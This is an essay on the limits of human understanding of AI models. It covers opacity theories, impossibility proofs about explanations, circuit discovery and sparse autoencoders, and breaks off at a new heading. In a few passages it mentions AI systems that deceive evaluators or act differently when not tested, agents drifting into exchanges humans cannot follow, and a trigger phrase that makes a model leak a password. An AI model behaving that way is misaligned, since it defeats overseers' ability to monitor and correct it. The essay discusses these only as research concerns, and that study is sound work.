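# Can humans understand the artificial agents they build?

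## What it means to understand an artificial agent

An artificial agent is something people have made that acts toward goals. Chatbots fit this description, as do the software assistants that companies sell to write code or book travel. Companies and states also fit it, in a way of speaking that dates from the seventeenth century. Somewhat oddly, people struggle to understand things they have made, and with artificial intelligence (AI) even the engineers struggle. Ganguli (2026) writes of AI in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that "we hardly understand how it works". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. How far they are right depends on who is trying to understand a system and what they want to know about it.

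### How training produces a model

An ordinary program does what it does because somebody wrote instructions for it. If a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, to use Amodei's example, a programmer put the tip button there, and another programmer can find the lines responsible. For the systems behind chatbots, engineers write only a frame, a neural network made up of many small units, called neurons, that do arithmetic. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by another number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes on a single number, its activation. Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and −1. The sum is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. A common rule turns every negative sum into zero, so the activation is 0. If the second weight were 1 instead of −1, the activation would be 4. A neuron does little more than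 this, but a large language model, the kind of network that produces text, has billions of weights.

The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, for every fragment of a word). The program compares those probabilities with the word that came next. It then uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight would have made the right word more probable, and nudges all the weights that way. It repeats this over trillions of words. No person picks any of the values. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions or gets through long problems. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, improvements in ability increasingly come from this later stage.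 After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one question to the next.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anyone can read the chain of thought, but the same arithmetic generates both it and the answer, and it takes experiments to find out whether the written reasoning explains the answer.

Amodei, quoting his colleague Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built". In Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, Ted Sumers, another Anthropic researcher, compares the work to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, and the plant grows by itself. But engineers have more complete information than gardeners do, because a model's owner has every number in it, while nobody has a complete readout of a plant.

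### Why every number is not an explanation

Someone who downloads a model's weights can replay any answer exactly, record every activation, change a weight and run the model again, yet still not understand why it gave that answer. The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a system can contain all the information that produces an output, but not in the form of reasons that even a skilled person could follow.

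Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan. In one sense, the bank can explain the refusal completely by printing out the several billion multiplications that produced it. The printout would be accurate but useless to the applicant, who may want to know whether the model counted their postcode against them. The bank could run the model again with a different postcode and see whether the answer changes. This would be informative, but the bank would be learning from an experiment on the system rather than from reading its weights.

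The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents, a distinction Greif takes up in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A person might follow the arithmetic through a layer of the bank's model and still not know whether a given activation has to do with income, neighbourhood, or something for which people have no word. Size is an obvious possible cause of this opacity, but Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five common properties of these networks as possible sources and describes the true source as less than clear.

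### Predicting, explaining and changing

Understanding an artificial agent can mean at least three things: predicting what it will do, explaining why it did something, or knowing how to change it. These abilities often occur together, and people switch from one meaning to another without noticing.

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict it, explain it or control it, and a person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, the shower in an old flat might go cold whenever somebody washes up in the kitchen. The tenant can predict this to the second without knowing why it happens. A plumber on the phone can explain that the boiler heats only so much water a minute, so two open taps each get cooler water, but can't predict the tenant's next cold shower without knowing when anyone washes up. A weekend guest who has learned to turn the red dial a quarter to the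 left can fix the problem without knowing the pattern or the cause. All three might say they understand the shower. Psychologists have found that people overrate their grasp of common objects until they have to explain one. *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition*, which summarizes this work, suggests that this is because people fail to separate what they know from what others around them know.

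The same mixtures occur with AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins so far, and comparison with data shows that a high fraction of the predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this record justifies people in believing the next prediction. Biologists can therefore foresee that the system will probably be right without being able to explain how it reaches its predictions. People can also change a model without a full account of how it composes a sentence. In an experiment Amodei describes, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations that went with the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, which made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

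Predicting an agent's behaviour reliably, without knowing how it works inside, seems to be enough for many everyday uses. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI?* observes that people trust one another without knowing anything about neurons. They go by whether someone is consistent, can justify themselves and responds to criticism. The article proposes judging AI by similar signs, though it grants that safety work still requires looking inside the system. This approach is weakest in the case that worries Amodei, a system that deceives. People would see good behaviour whether or not the system was deceiving them, and Amodei compares questioning it to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A track record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in conditions unlike those in which people compiled it.

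### What makes a system opaque

A system is opaque to a person who cannot learn what they need to know about how it reaches its results. Philosophers and social scientists classify opacity in several ways, and each suggests a different remedy.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to read code even when it is published, and learned systems work on a scale and in a manner that even skilled people with full access cannot follow. Burrell's example of the third is a network that recognises handwritten digits without breaking them down into the bars and loops that a person would look for. A law that forced a company to publish its model's weights would end the secrecy but leave the other two sources in place. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without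 knowing* (2016), warn against assuming that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, defined opacity relative to a knower. He started from computer simulation, but saw some thirty years ago that the debates about it might also bear on neural networks (Crooked Timber 2026). Under his 2009 definition, which Greif quotes in full, a process is opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if X does not at that time know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". So a model can be opaque to a judge and less so to an engineer who testifies, or opaque this year and not next. It is *essentially* opaque to X if knowing all those elements is "impossible, given the nature of X". Greif interprets this impossibility as a matter of the real limits on how much information a particular kind of creature can handle. Humphreys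 also considered a science that AI systems could follow and people could not. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a further grade, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements no one can know.

Accounts of opacity differ on how much time matters. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, counts a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps "in a timely manner". Creel objects to putting speed at the centre, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards. Both seem right about different people. An investigator can wait for an explanation, but an operator who has ten seconds to stop a transaction cannot, so the system is opaque to the operator even if a good report is available later.

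Creel's own account distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that take it from input to output.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code puts that algorithm into effect.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

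The code that runs a language model is short, and engineers understand it well. They can log a run down to the last activation, and they know the training algorithm because people wrote it. But they mostly don't know the algorithm that training produced. Systems that aren't learned can have the same problem. Creel discusses climate models that programmers have extended for years with "kludges", local fixes that make the model work for no principled reason, until no one can state what algorithm the whole model follows.

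Humphreys concluded from this that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this is premature and gives a good example from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, where software keeps about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur each second and discards the rest. Physicists there were considering a learned system for the sorting whose choices nobody could reconstruct, and some of their colleagues called the change "a nightmare". Trial and error works only if somebody can see the errors, and if the software discarded a collision that would have overturned a theory, nobody could find the mistake from the record of what it kept.

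Beisbart's encyclopedia entry, published in October 2026, describes the study of AI and knowledge as not yet an established field. It still treats the meaning of opacity, its sources and the value of removing it as separate open questions. Computer scientists struggle to explain why a system gives a certain output for a certain input, and also why some models do so well on data they have never processed. The entry separates these two puzzles, which people tend to confuse, and solving one would not solve the other.

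Some papers apply Humphreys's definition to AI directly. One of them, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, finds a "high degree of epistemic opacity" in learned models. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) treats researchers' complaints as symptoms and Humphreys's definition as a proposed diagnosis, and concludes that the diagnosis covers only part of the problem. Another part is that researchers have no informative higher-level description of what a model does. That fits the bank's printout, which contains every element but no explanation. Counting the higher-level description among the "relevant elements" could rescue Humphreys's definition, but would make it nearly a tautology.

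### Companies and states as artificial agents

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by calling the state an "artificial man", which people build and which then acts with a strength none of them has alone. David Runciman extends this idea to AI in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that people gave states and corporations a good deal of control over their lives long before they had computers, and that this history is the nearest precedent for what they are now doing with AI. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it forms something like beliefs and goals and acts on them, and that its beliefs need not match those of its members in any simple way.

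For example, a company's board might have three members and one rule, which is to release a new AI model if and only if the model is both safe and lawful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it lawful? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member of the board is consistent, but the board's majority votes contradict each other. A majority holds that the model is safe, a majority holds that it is lawful, and a majority votes against releasing it, even though the rule is to release a model that is both safe and lawful. If the board votes directly on release, it refuses. If it votes only on the two conditions and applies the rule, it releases the model over the objections of two of its three members. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all voters alike and all propositions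 alike, and always returns a complete set of answers, can avoid such contradictions for every possible combination of votes.

Now suppose the board refuses and a reporter asks why. The board as a body holds neither that the model is unsafe nor that it is unlawful. Two members caused the refusal, and they disagree about what is wrong. The board's secretary, who has all the ballots and knows the voting procedure, could have predicted the outcome with certainty and could have reversed it by switching procedures. Yet even with full access to the parts, the secretary can't give the reporter a reason that the board as a body accepts.

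The comparison to a neural network is limited, because B and C can meet, discover that they disagree, and settle on a reason, which neurons can't do. A neural network also has many more than three neurons. Still, a person who uses a chatbot is dealing with two artificial agents, the model and the company that runs it, and may find either one hard to understand.

### The claim that time is running out

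The members of a board at least argue in a language that outsiders speak. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, doubt that AI systems will continue to do so. In June 2026 they argued in an editorial in the journal *Science* that people have a narrowing window in which to understand AI. They warn that without sustained effort, people could end up relying on AI that they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*).

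According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Horvitz and West think partial understanding is useful, above all for catching risks early, and do not ask that anyone understand every parameter. They worry that even partial understanding will be lost, in more than one way. *Operational opacity* arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, and people see the results improve but no longer understand what produces them. *Interactional opacity* arises when AI agents communicate mostly with one another, and their exchanges move away from human language and patterns of reasoning while still working well among themselves. Horvitz and West also describe an imbalance in which an assistant that stays with a person for a long time can build up a detailed model of that person, including their fears and need for company, while the person's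 knowledge of the assistant shrinks. And people may simply "lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which no laboratory technique would fix.

Their technical remedies are that systems that help to build other systems should also produce explanations people can examine, and that developers should favour ways for agents to communicate that people can follow. Amodei described a similar race in 2025 but was more hopeful, betting that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models.

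The editorial is an argument by two well-placed researchers, and it does not measure whether the window is closing, or how fast. The claim holds only if AI systems become harder to explain faster than methods of explanation improve, and if people cannot make do with prediction and control where explanation fails. Either condition could turn out to be false.

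## What proofs and arguments say about the limits of understanding

A proof that people can never explain a large model would remove the need to wait and see whether methods of explanation catch up with AI. Several recent papers offer proofs of roughly this kind, and others argue for stronger conclusions on philosophical grounds. A simple counting argument shows what the proofs about explanation length rely on.

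### Counting short explanations

A lender who asks five yes-or-no questions before approving or refusing a loan can get 2^5 = 32 combinations of answers. A lending rule must give a decision for each combination, so there are 2^32 possible rules, a little over four billion. If an explanation of the rule must fit into 20 bits (binary digits), there are only 2^20 possible explanations, about a million, and each can identify at most one rule. So at most one rule in 4,096 has an exact explanation of that length. A better language for explanations would change which rules have short explanations, but it wouldn't raise this limit.

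Counting doesn't identify which rules lack a short description. "Approve anyone with at least three yeses" is short in any sensible language, and so are most rules that a human lender would think of. A typical rule among the four billion is a patternless list of 32 verdicts, and there is no special reason to expect a model trained on data with patterns in it to learn one of those.

The argument also depends heavily on requiring an exact explanation. Twenty bits are too few to state most of these rules exactly, but they are enough to describe every rule correctly on at least 26 of the 32 combinations. Nineteen of the bits can list the verdicts for 19 combinations, and the last bit can record whether yes or no is more common among the other 13, which leaves at most six errors. A scheme built from error-correcting codes lowers that maximum to four.

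*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a general version of the point about exactness. It treats an explanation as a second, simpler function *g* that imitates the model *f*, and measures each by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's Complexity Gap theorem states that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, *g* and *f* differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. This is impossible because that program is shorter than the shortest program for *f*.

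This proof is valid, but it follows almost directly from the definition, and a single error among trillions of inputs is enough to satisfy it. It also measures a model by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce it, which may be far smaller than the model's file of weights. A network with a billion weights that had learned only to add two numbers would have an exact one-line explanation. Nobody knows how large the difference is for a real model, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

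Rao also makes the stronger but mistaken claim that, for random yes-or-no functions, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The lender's trick provides a counterexample. An explanation can list the answers for 60% of the inputs and give the rest whichever answer is more common among them, which makes it about 60% as long as the full list and wrong on at most 20% of the inputs. Even for random functions, accuracy falls gradually as explanations get shorter.

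### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They prove that an AI system cannot work in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They turn each condition into something measurable:

- The environment is complex if it takes a long program to get from an input *x* to the right output *y*. The length of the shortest such program is *C*(*y*|*x*).
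- The model performs well if it gives the right output a high probability, *Q*(*y*|*x*). The penalty is −log *Q*(*y*|*x*), a measure of surprise. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits.
- The explanation *e* is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can read it and work out, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every output the model might give.
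- An interpretable explanation must at least be short. Short explanations can still be baffling, but an impossibility proof needs only a necessary condition.

The theorem is an inequality, in which |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, *L* is the number of bits per character, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output:

−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

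To see why it holds, imagine sending *y* to a friend who already has *x*. You first send the explanation, which the friend's computer uses to work out the model's probabilities. You then send a code for *y*. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard method, gives likely outputs short codes and unlikely outputs long ones, so the code for *y* takes about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. Together, the explanation and the code let the computer produce *y* from *x*, so they amount to a program for *y* and can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithm on the left accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation stops and the code starts.

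If the right output takes 1,000 bits to produce and the model gives it a probability of 2^−300, the surprise is 300 bits and the explanation has to supply roughly the other 700. That is 100 characters at 7 bits per character. If the model improves until the surprise is only 50 bits, the explanation needs about 136 characters.

A person could easily read an explanation of either length, and the bound is weak in general. A program can always produce *y* by printing it, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is never much more than the length of *y*. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than a single output, which is about a page for a chatbot that writes a page and almost nothing for a bank's model that answers yes or no.

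The inequality gives a bigger number when a long list of questions counts as one input and the list of answers counts as one output. A complete explanation of a chatbot must then contain, in some form, every unguessable fact that the chatbot reliably gets right. This is a good reason to expect complete explanations to be enormous. But the same argument applies to a phone book, which nobody finds mysterious even though it can't be faithfully summarised in a paragraph.

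A model's weights describe it completely and faithfully, but they are far too long to help a reader. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits a year, while a model with a billion weights, small by 2026 standards, has 16 billion. They conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the use at hand. They leave to future work how good an incomplete explanation can be.

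### The cost of finding a circuit

A short explanation may exist and still be hard to find. Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that carry out one of a model's abilities. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how much computing such searches require. In one of the simplest, the task is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's original output on a single input when all other neurons are switched off. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it. But a network of 100 neurons has 2^100 possible subsets, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

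Adolfi and colleagues proved that this search and many like it are NP-hard. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. The search is still hard when the network is shallow. Many of the searches also remain hard if we accept a circuit close to the smallest, or a method that occasionally fails. The proofs apply to multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that is also a component of today's language models.

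Adolfi and colleagues also distinguish local circuits, which have to work only on a known set of inputs, from global circuits, which have to work on every possible input. The two kinds differ in how hard they are to find. Adolfi and colleagues use this distinction to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on the inputs researchers tried but not on others.

These results concern the worst case. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet delivery firms plan routes every day, because real road maps are not the worst case and a fairly short route is good enough. Finding circuits in trained networks might be similarly manageable. Adolfi and colleagues doubt it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or return circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. That is some evidence that the problem is hard in practice, but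 poor methods would fail in the same ways on an easy problem.

Some more modest searches are provably manageable. A "quasi-minimal" circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron that it is known to need, though its other neurons may do nothing useful. One way to find such a circuit is to switch off the network's neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks. The circuit consists of the neurons that were still on just before the break, and the last one switched off is the one it is known to need. For 100 neurons this takes at most 100 runs. Removing that neuron from the full network might not stop the behaviour, because another part of the network may do the same job. Other work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

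### Brains, programs and institutions

Very little in these proofs is specific to AI. The Complexity Gap theorem applies to a tax code as much as to a neural network. If the code is complicated enough, any one-page guide to it must be wrong about some taxpayer, though most people can still use the guide because it is right about them. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue that scientists who study cognitive systems would face a computational hardness like the one for circuits, even if every other obstacle disappeared. They found that approximation would not remove it.

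In theory, ordinary software is harder to analyze than a neural network. Henry Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no algorithm can answer any nontrivial question about what programs compute and be right about every program. Engineers still prove useful things about particular programs, partly because programmers write code in small parts with stated purposes. Developers don't make neural networks form such parts during training, so this success with software is only partly reassuring.

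An explanation of an institution's decision can be short and complete and still be unsatisfying. A small table fully explains the three-member board's refusal, but the board had no agreed reason for it.

These theorems don't show that people cannot understand AI, because the same reasoning would apply to brains and tax law, of which people have a useful partial understanding. The theorems also leave room for explanations with a particular purpose. For example, the question of whether an applicant's postcode changed a bank's decision has a yes-or-no answer, however large the model is. Partial explanations are weakest where exceptions matter most. An explanation that matched a model on all but one input in a billion would be excellent for most purposes, but that input might be the phrase that makes the model leak a password, and none of the theorems help to find it.

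### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that human-readable rules cannot capture whatever large language models can do beyond expert systems. This is a much stronger claim than any of the theorems make. Expert systems dominated AI in the 1980s, and engineers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into IF-THEN rules. Cheng argues by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a language model, which for Cheng means writing down human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input, those rules would be an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

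The expert systems that people built were weaker, but they contained rules that specialists could state and engineers could type in. Their failure tells us little about rules that nobody thought of. For any language model, there is a set of IF-THEN rules that matches it exactly, because a neuron's arithmetic can itself be written as rules (if the sum is negative, output zero). That set is billions of rules long, so Cheng could reply that only sets short enough to read should count. The argument would then need a proof that every short set fails. Rao's theorem, which Cheng cites, guarantees only that such a set gets at least one input wrong, and that input may not be a valuable one.

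Cheng also argues from skill. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, Cook Ding carves an ox perfectly but cannot put the skill into words. The right wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on the knife's depth, which depends on the force of the last stroke. Cheng thinks that words and formulas can never capture quantities that all depend on one another continuously, because words and formulas come in separate pieces. But Newton's law of gravitation describes in one line how the planets all pull on one another continuously. Neural networks also normally run on digital computers, which work in separate steps on numbers of limited precision. The length of the description looks like a more serious obstacle than continuity.

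Cheng also argues that a model can't explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem shows that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from them. It doesn't prevent self-description. Gödel's own argument uses arithmetic to describe proofs in arithmetic, and programming students sometimes write programs that print their own source code.

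A weaker version of the thesis is believable. Experts often know more than they can say, and training seems to capture some of what interviews missed. This is no reason to stop trying to explain models, and Cheng agrees that partial explanation is worth having, especially where it narrows "the most dangerous blind spots".

### Concepts with no human counterpart

Even a short and accurate explanation would fail if it relied on ideas people don't have. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may make and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations. In one of their hypothetical examples, a pattern of activations responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, to a deceptive cadence in music (where the harmony prepares one ending and supplies another), and to an exception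 that changes how a legal rule should be read. People might describe all three as "thwarted expectations", but that phrase would only approximate the more precise distinction the model tracked.

Their formal argument also relies on counting. They treat a model's possible internal states as an infinite set, and a property as any subset of it, such as the states in which the model is representing Paris. Georg Cantor's work on infinity implies that an infinite set has more subsets than there are finite strings of symbols, so some properties have no finite description in any language. A real computer has a finite number of states, *N*, but there are still 2^*N* properties, most of which would take impossibly long to describe.

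The same argument applies to a thermometer, if its readings are idealised as a continuous range, yet nobody thinks a thermometer has alien concepts. The argument also misses the distinctions that matter, which are the ones a trained model computes. Because the model is finite, each of these has a finite description, such as "activation 4,017 in layer 12 is above 0.3". Such a description might mean nothing to anyone, but the counting argument does not show that it must. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the subsets are meaningless, and call it an empirical question whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

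The paper's better argument is about how researchers search. To search for deception inside a model, researchers typically gather deceptive and honest examples and look for a pattern of activations that separates them. This method can only find concepts that somebody has already named, so a long record of finding familiar concepts is weak evidence that there are no others. But as the paper also says, models learn mostly from human-written text, which is a reason to expect their concepts to overlap heavily with human ones.

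The best reply is that people can learn new concepts. Nobody had the concept of entropy before the nineteenth century, and physics students now learn it from definitions, examples and exercises. If researchers can detect a strange pattern in a model, switch it on and off and collect examples of it, they have good material for teaching it. Pierucci and colleagues similarly want their programme to lead, where possible, to "eventual semantic understanding". So in many cases, people may lack a concept only for now. A distinction too intricate for anyone to hold in mind would be harder to learn, but the difficulty there is again its length.

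In the meantime, the possibility matters for safety testing, because testers look for dangers they can name, such as deception and power seeking, and might miss a harmful tendency that doesn't fit those categories. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want methods for monitoring and constraining internal patterns before anyone can interpret them. They see a parallel in mathematics, where people can check that a result is true before anyone has a good grasp of why. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents had found the solution, and it came with a version that a computer can check line by line.

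### Whether the demand for explanation is reasonable

According to a line of thought that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, part of the demand for explanation comes from a confusion about language. When a driver brakes hard and says "a child ran out", that explains the braking, and nobody asks which brain cells fired. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein held that an explanation serves to clear up or prevent a particular misunderstanding, not every misunderstanding someone could imagine. On this view, once people know what a model did with a request and what would have changed its answer, they may have all the explanation there is. Someone who still wants to know what the model "really" understood may be asking for something no discovery could supply.

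This may dispose of some questions about AI, but the pressing ones remain. There are answers to whether the postcode counted against the loan applicant and whether a model behaves the same way when it detects no sign of a test, though investigators may fail to find them. The driver's remark also satisfies people because they know a lot about drivers. They know that the reasons drivers give for braking are usually the real ones, but they can't assume the same about a model's explanations.

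In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors argue that critics of AI apply a double standard, asking too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that human decisions are less transparent than they seem. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position had influenced it. Zerilli and his co-authors point out that people justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, and think that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form, without describing the algorithm's inner workings.

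Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations. There are good reasons to agree. A bank may use one model for a million applications, so a hidden flaw can repeat across all of them, whereas a thousand loan officers have different prejudices. People can also guess at a loan officer's reasoning from their own, which is risky with a system that makes mistakes no person would make. Finally, investigators can rerun a model's decision with a single fact changed, and they shouldn't skip this test just because it can't be done with a loan officer.

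Zerilli and co-authors seem right that the applicant needs the kind of reason a good loan officer would give, not an explanation of how the network works. But the shoppers gave ordinary reasons too, and those reasons were false. Before the bank lets a model decide a million cases, somebody has to check that the reasons applicants receive are the ones that affected the model's decisions.

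## What researchers find when they examine a model's parts

An auditor who wants to compare a bank's stated reasons with what its model did can start with the model's neurons. Anyone with the weights can collect the inputs that strongly activate a neuron. If late payments activated one neuron and certain postcodes activated another, the auditor could trace how each neuron affected the decision. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* take this approach, breaking a network into components in the hope that people who understand the components and their connections can reason about the whole.

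### Why neurons looked unreadable

Early results were discouraging because some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. Inception v1, an image-recognition network from 2014, has a neuron that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An auditor learns very little from a high activation in such a neuron, since the cause could be, for example, either a citation or Korean text.

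The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons must represent three concepts. It can use the activations (1, 0) for chess, (−0.5, 0.87) for rain and (−0.5, −0.87) for tax. Drawn as arrows, these pairs all have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart.

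A later part of the network tests whether a text is about rain by multiplying each activation by the matching number in rain's pair and adding the results. This sum is called the dot product. For a text only about rain, the score for rain is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The score for chess is −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5, and the score for tax is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. If the network then turns negative scores into zero, only the score for rain is left.

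| Text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Chess score | Rain score | Tax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| rain | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| tax | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| chess and rain | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trick works badly when concepts occur together. A text about chess and rain gets only half the proper score for each, and a text about all three concepts looks the same as a text about none of them. This matters little if the concepts are rare. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, only about 1% of the texts that mention any of them mention more than one. The trick lets two neurons represent just one extra concept, but a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

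A researcher who studied these two neurons one at a time would be confused, because Neuron 1 has the same activation for rain as for tax, and nothing about rain or tax explains why.

### How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing

If networks store concepts like this, researchers have to find the directions, which nobody knows in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for them. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons:

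1. They ran text through the language model and recorded the 512 activations at each of 8 billion points.
2. The autoencoder turned each list of 512 activations into a longer list of feature strengths. Each strength was a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with zero in place of any negative result.
3. The autoencoder then rebuilt the original list as *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *x* is the list of activations, each *f* is a feature's strength, each *d* is that feature's direction and *b* is a constant list.
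4. Training adjusted the autoencoder's weights to keep both the rebuilding error and the sum of the strengths small.

The penalty on the strengths makes the autoencoder separate the mixed features. In the example with two neurons, the three directions add up to zero, so the activations (−0.5, 0.87) equal one unit of rain and also two units of rain plus one each of chess and tax. Both descriptions are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the first. Nobody specifies the features in advance. People name each one afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

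Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072 features, concentrated on a set of 4,096, and judged the typical feature interpretable. But the median neuron in the same model scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures appear in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) by Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project.

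Other measures had found more neurons to be readable. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier work, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model, and a different rule for computing activations raised this to 60%. The new rule may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find. The gap between 1.7% and 35% suggests that the results depend a good deal on what researchers count as readable.

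Still, sparse autoencoders became the field's main hope. A complete dictionary of features would have let researchers monitor a model for a particular concept, or show that it had used a particular fact to reach an answer. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge by applying the method to one of the company's commercial models in 2024.

The dictionaries were far from complete, however. Researchers can test one by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Under the usual way of reporting this damage, an autoencoder might capture only 10% of a model's features and still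 seem to lose little. Autoencoders can also produce readable-looking features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Google DeepMind gives up on the complete account

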